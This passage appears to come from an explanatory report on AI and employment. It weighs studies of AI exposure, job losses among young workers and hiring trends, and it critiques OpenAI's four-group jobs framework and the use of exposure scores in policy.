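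In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) emphasize a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This figure isn't adjusted for changes at each firm, so it can't be compared with the earlier 16%. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

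A gap of 19% can arise without 19% of these young people losing their jobs, because the gap also widens when they take jobs in less exposed occupations instead. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young workers, and ten people who would have entered the exposed jobs find work in the others. Employment is then 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown.

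The gap comes mainly from less hiring, not more departures. This is consistent with AI taking over entry-level work, but people also leave this age group when they turn 26, so any slowdown in hiring would affect this group first.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to complement their own work, especially for experienced workers. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the classification comes from conversations with Claude, which don't show whether an employer needed fewer people afterwards.

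Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have estimated the effect of AI, and they report several problems. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the exposed occupations were roughly back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI affects graduates' work the most.

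The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Better matching of job titles to occupations changed the estimates that adjust for each firm more than it changed the raw figures. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than the 16% and 19% figures.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, up to September 2026. It compares the logarithms of employment in four groups:

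R = (young − older workers in exposed jobs) − (young − older workers in other jobs)

The paper finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs declined relative to that of workers aged 30 to 49, when compared with the same ratio in other jobs. This relative decline can occur because older workers gain exposed jobs or young workers gain other jobs, so it doesn't establish a general loss of employment among the young. The paper's test of interest rates was also too weak to rule them out as a cause.

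### Less hiring without more unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic looked for a rise in unemployment in the same government survey. They compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure to those with none, and found that the difference in unemployment had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The comparison could detect an effect of about 1 percentage point, which is enough to detect a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a much smaller effect.

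One study found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. The drop was only just statistically significant, and there was no such drop among older workers.

Slower hiring doesn't necessarily raise measured unemployment. A graduate who can't find a first job in an exposed occupation may stay in school, take other work or stop looking. The survey also records no previous occupation for someone who has never worked, so that person isn't counted in any occupation's unemployment rate.

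Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid part of this problem by studying recent graduates as a group. In June, July and August 2026, unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. This was still true when they also counted people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job.

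The clearest early losses were in freelance work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Studies of total employment in Denmark and the US found no clear link with AI. The argument about bundles may explain the difference. A client who buys a single translation has already separated that task from a job, so a freelancer has less protection than an employee whose other tasks still need a person.

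### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI in April 2026, adds two factors to the 2023 exposure ratings in an attempt to link exposure to changes in jobs. Human necessity means that a person has to do the work because it is physical, depends on a relationship, as in teaching or care, or legally requires someone to be accountable. Demand elasticity is the percentage increase in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1%.

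For small changes, if the price falls by the same percentage as productivity rises,

change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × productivity gain

Richmond's estimate of the elasticity of demand for home health aides is 0.8, so a 10% gain in productivity would reduce their employment by about 2%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same gain would increase employment by about 5%. Both calculations assume that wages are the whole cost, and the price would fall by less if they were only part of it.

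The framework sorts 921 occupations in three steps. It first puts jobs with little exposure in the group with less immediate change. It then identifies the jobs that grow with AI, which are those for which demand should grow enough to absorb the productivity gain. In the last step, the remaining jobs are classed as ones that will reorganize if a person is still necessary, and otherwise as at high risk of automation.

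| Group | Share of jobs | Working time exposed to AI | Working time reflected in ChatGPT use | Rise in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 0.3 points |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 0.3 points |
| Grows with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |

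ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the high-risk jobs as in jobs under less pressure, which Richmond presents as support for the framework. But use is almost as high in the jobs predicted to grow. In every group, ChatGPT use covers between 22% and 31% of the exposed time, and the share is highest in the jobs predicted to grow. The data mostly confirm that people use ChatGPT more in exposed jobs, and do little to distinguish jobs that will shrink from jobs that will grow. Unemployment doesn't distinguish them either, and it rose most in the least exposed group.

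OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in persuading governments that AI will change jobs more than it eliminates them. Its own GPT-5.4 models generated the ratings of human necessity and demand, and the ChatGPT data are private. Richmond calls the demand estimates rough approximations and says the four groups are not forecasts of job loss. The model's elasticities for teachers, 0.3 to 0.45, are around half a published Wisconsin estimate of 0.72.

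The group names also make the results sound milder than they are. Employment may decline in jobs that "will reorganize", so AI could reduce the number of workers in groups that make up 42% of jobs. The sorting of jobs into groups can also be unclear. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should help them grow, but OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists them as a likely example of jobs that will reorganize.

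Adding demand and human necessity improves on using exposure alone. However, the framework still starts from average exposure and doesn't measure how hard tasks are to separate, how much expertise they require, or how many would be left. Because that exposure is to language models, the framework would also be of little use for anticipating driverless trucks.

### Using exposure scores in policy

Exposure scores are most useful for deciding which jobs to examine more closely. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans suggests that decision-makers then ask which tasks AI affects, what expertise the remaining work needs, and whether workers can use the freed time to do that work better. They should also ask whether firms will redesign the job, how much demand will grow, and what the available data miss, such as longer hours or more intense work.

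Distributing retraining money by exposure alone could easily send it to the wrong people. Accountants and bookkeeping clerks both do exposed work, but the government expects only the clerks to decline in number. It would be safer to use the scores to choose which occupations to monitor, and to hold most of the money until hiring or pay begins to fall. Richmond similarly recommends early-warning systems and help changing jobs for the high-risk group, but recommends staffing standards and professional guidance for jobs that will be reorganized.

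Monitoring should include hiring by age, since the clearest changes have appeared there. A program that helps only people who have been laid off would miss graduates who were never hired. Monitoring should also track both employment and wages, because they can move in opposite directions. Computers greatly increased the employment of inventory clerks, for example, but their pay fell by 13%.

The relationship between exposure and projected job growth also depends on which score is used. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics' new categories only rank occupations, so the number of workers in the top category is not a count of jobs at risk.
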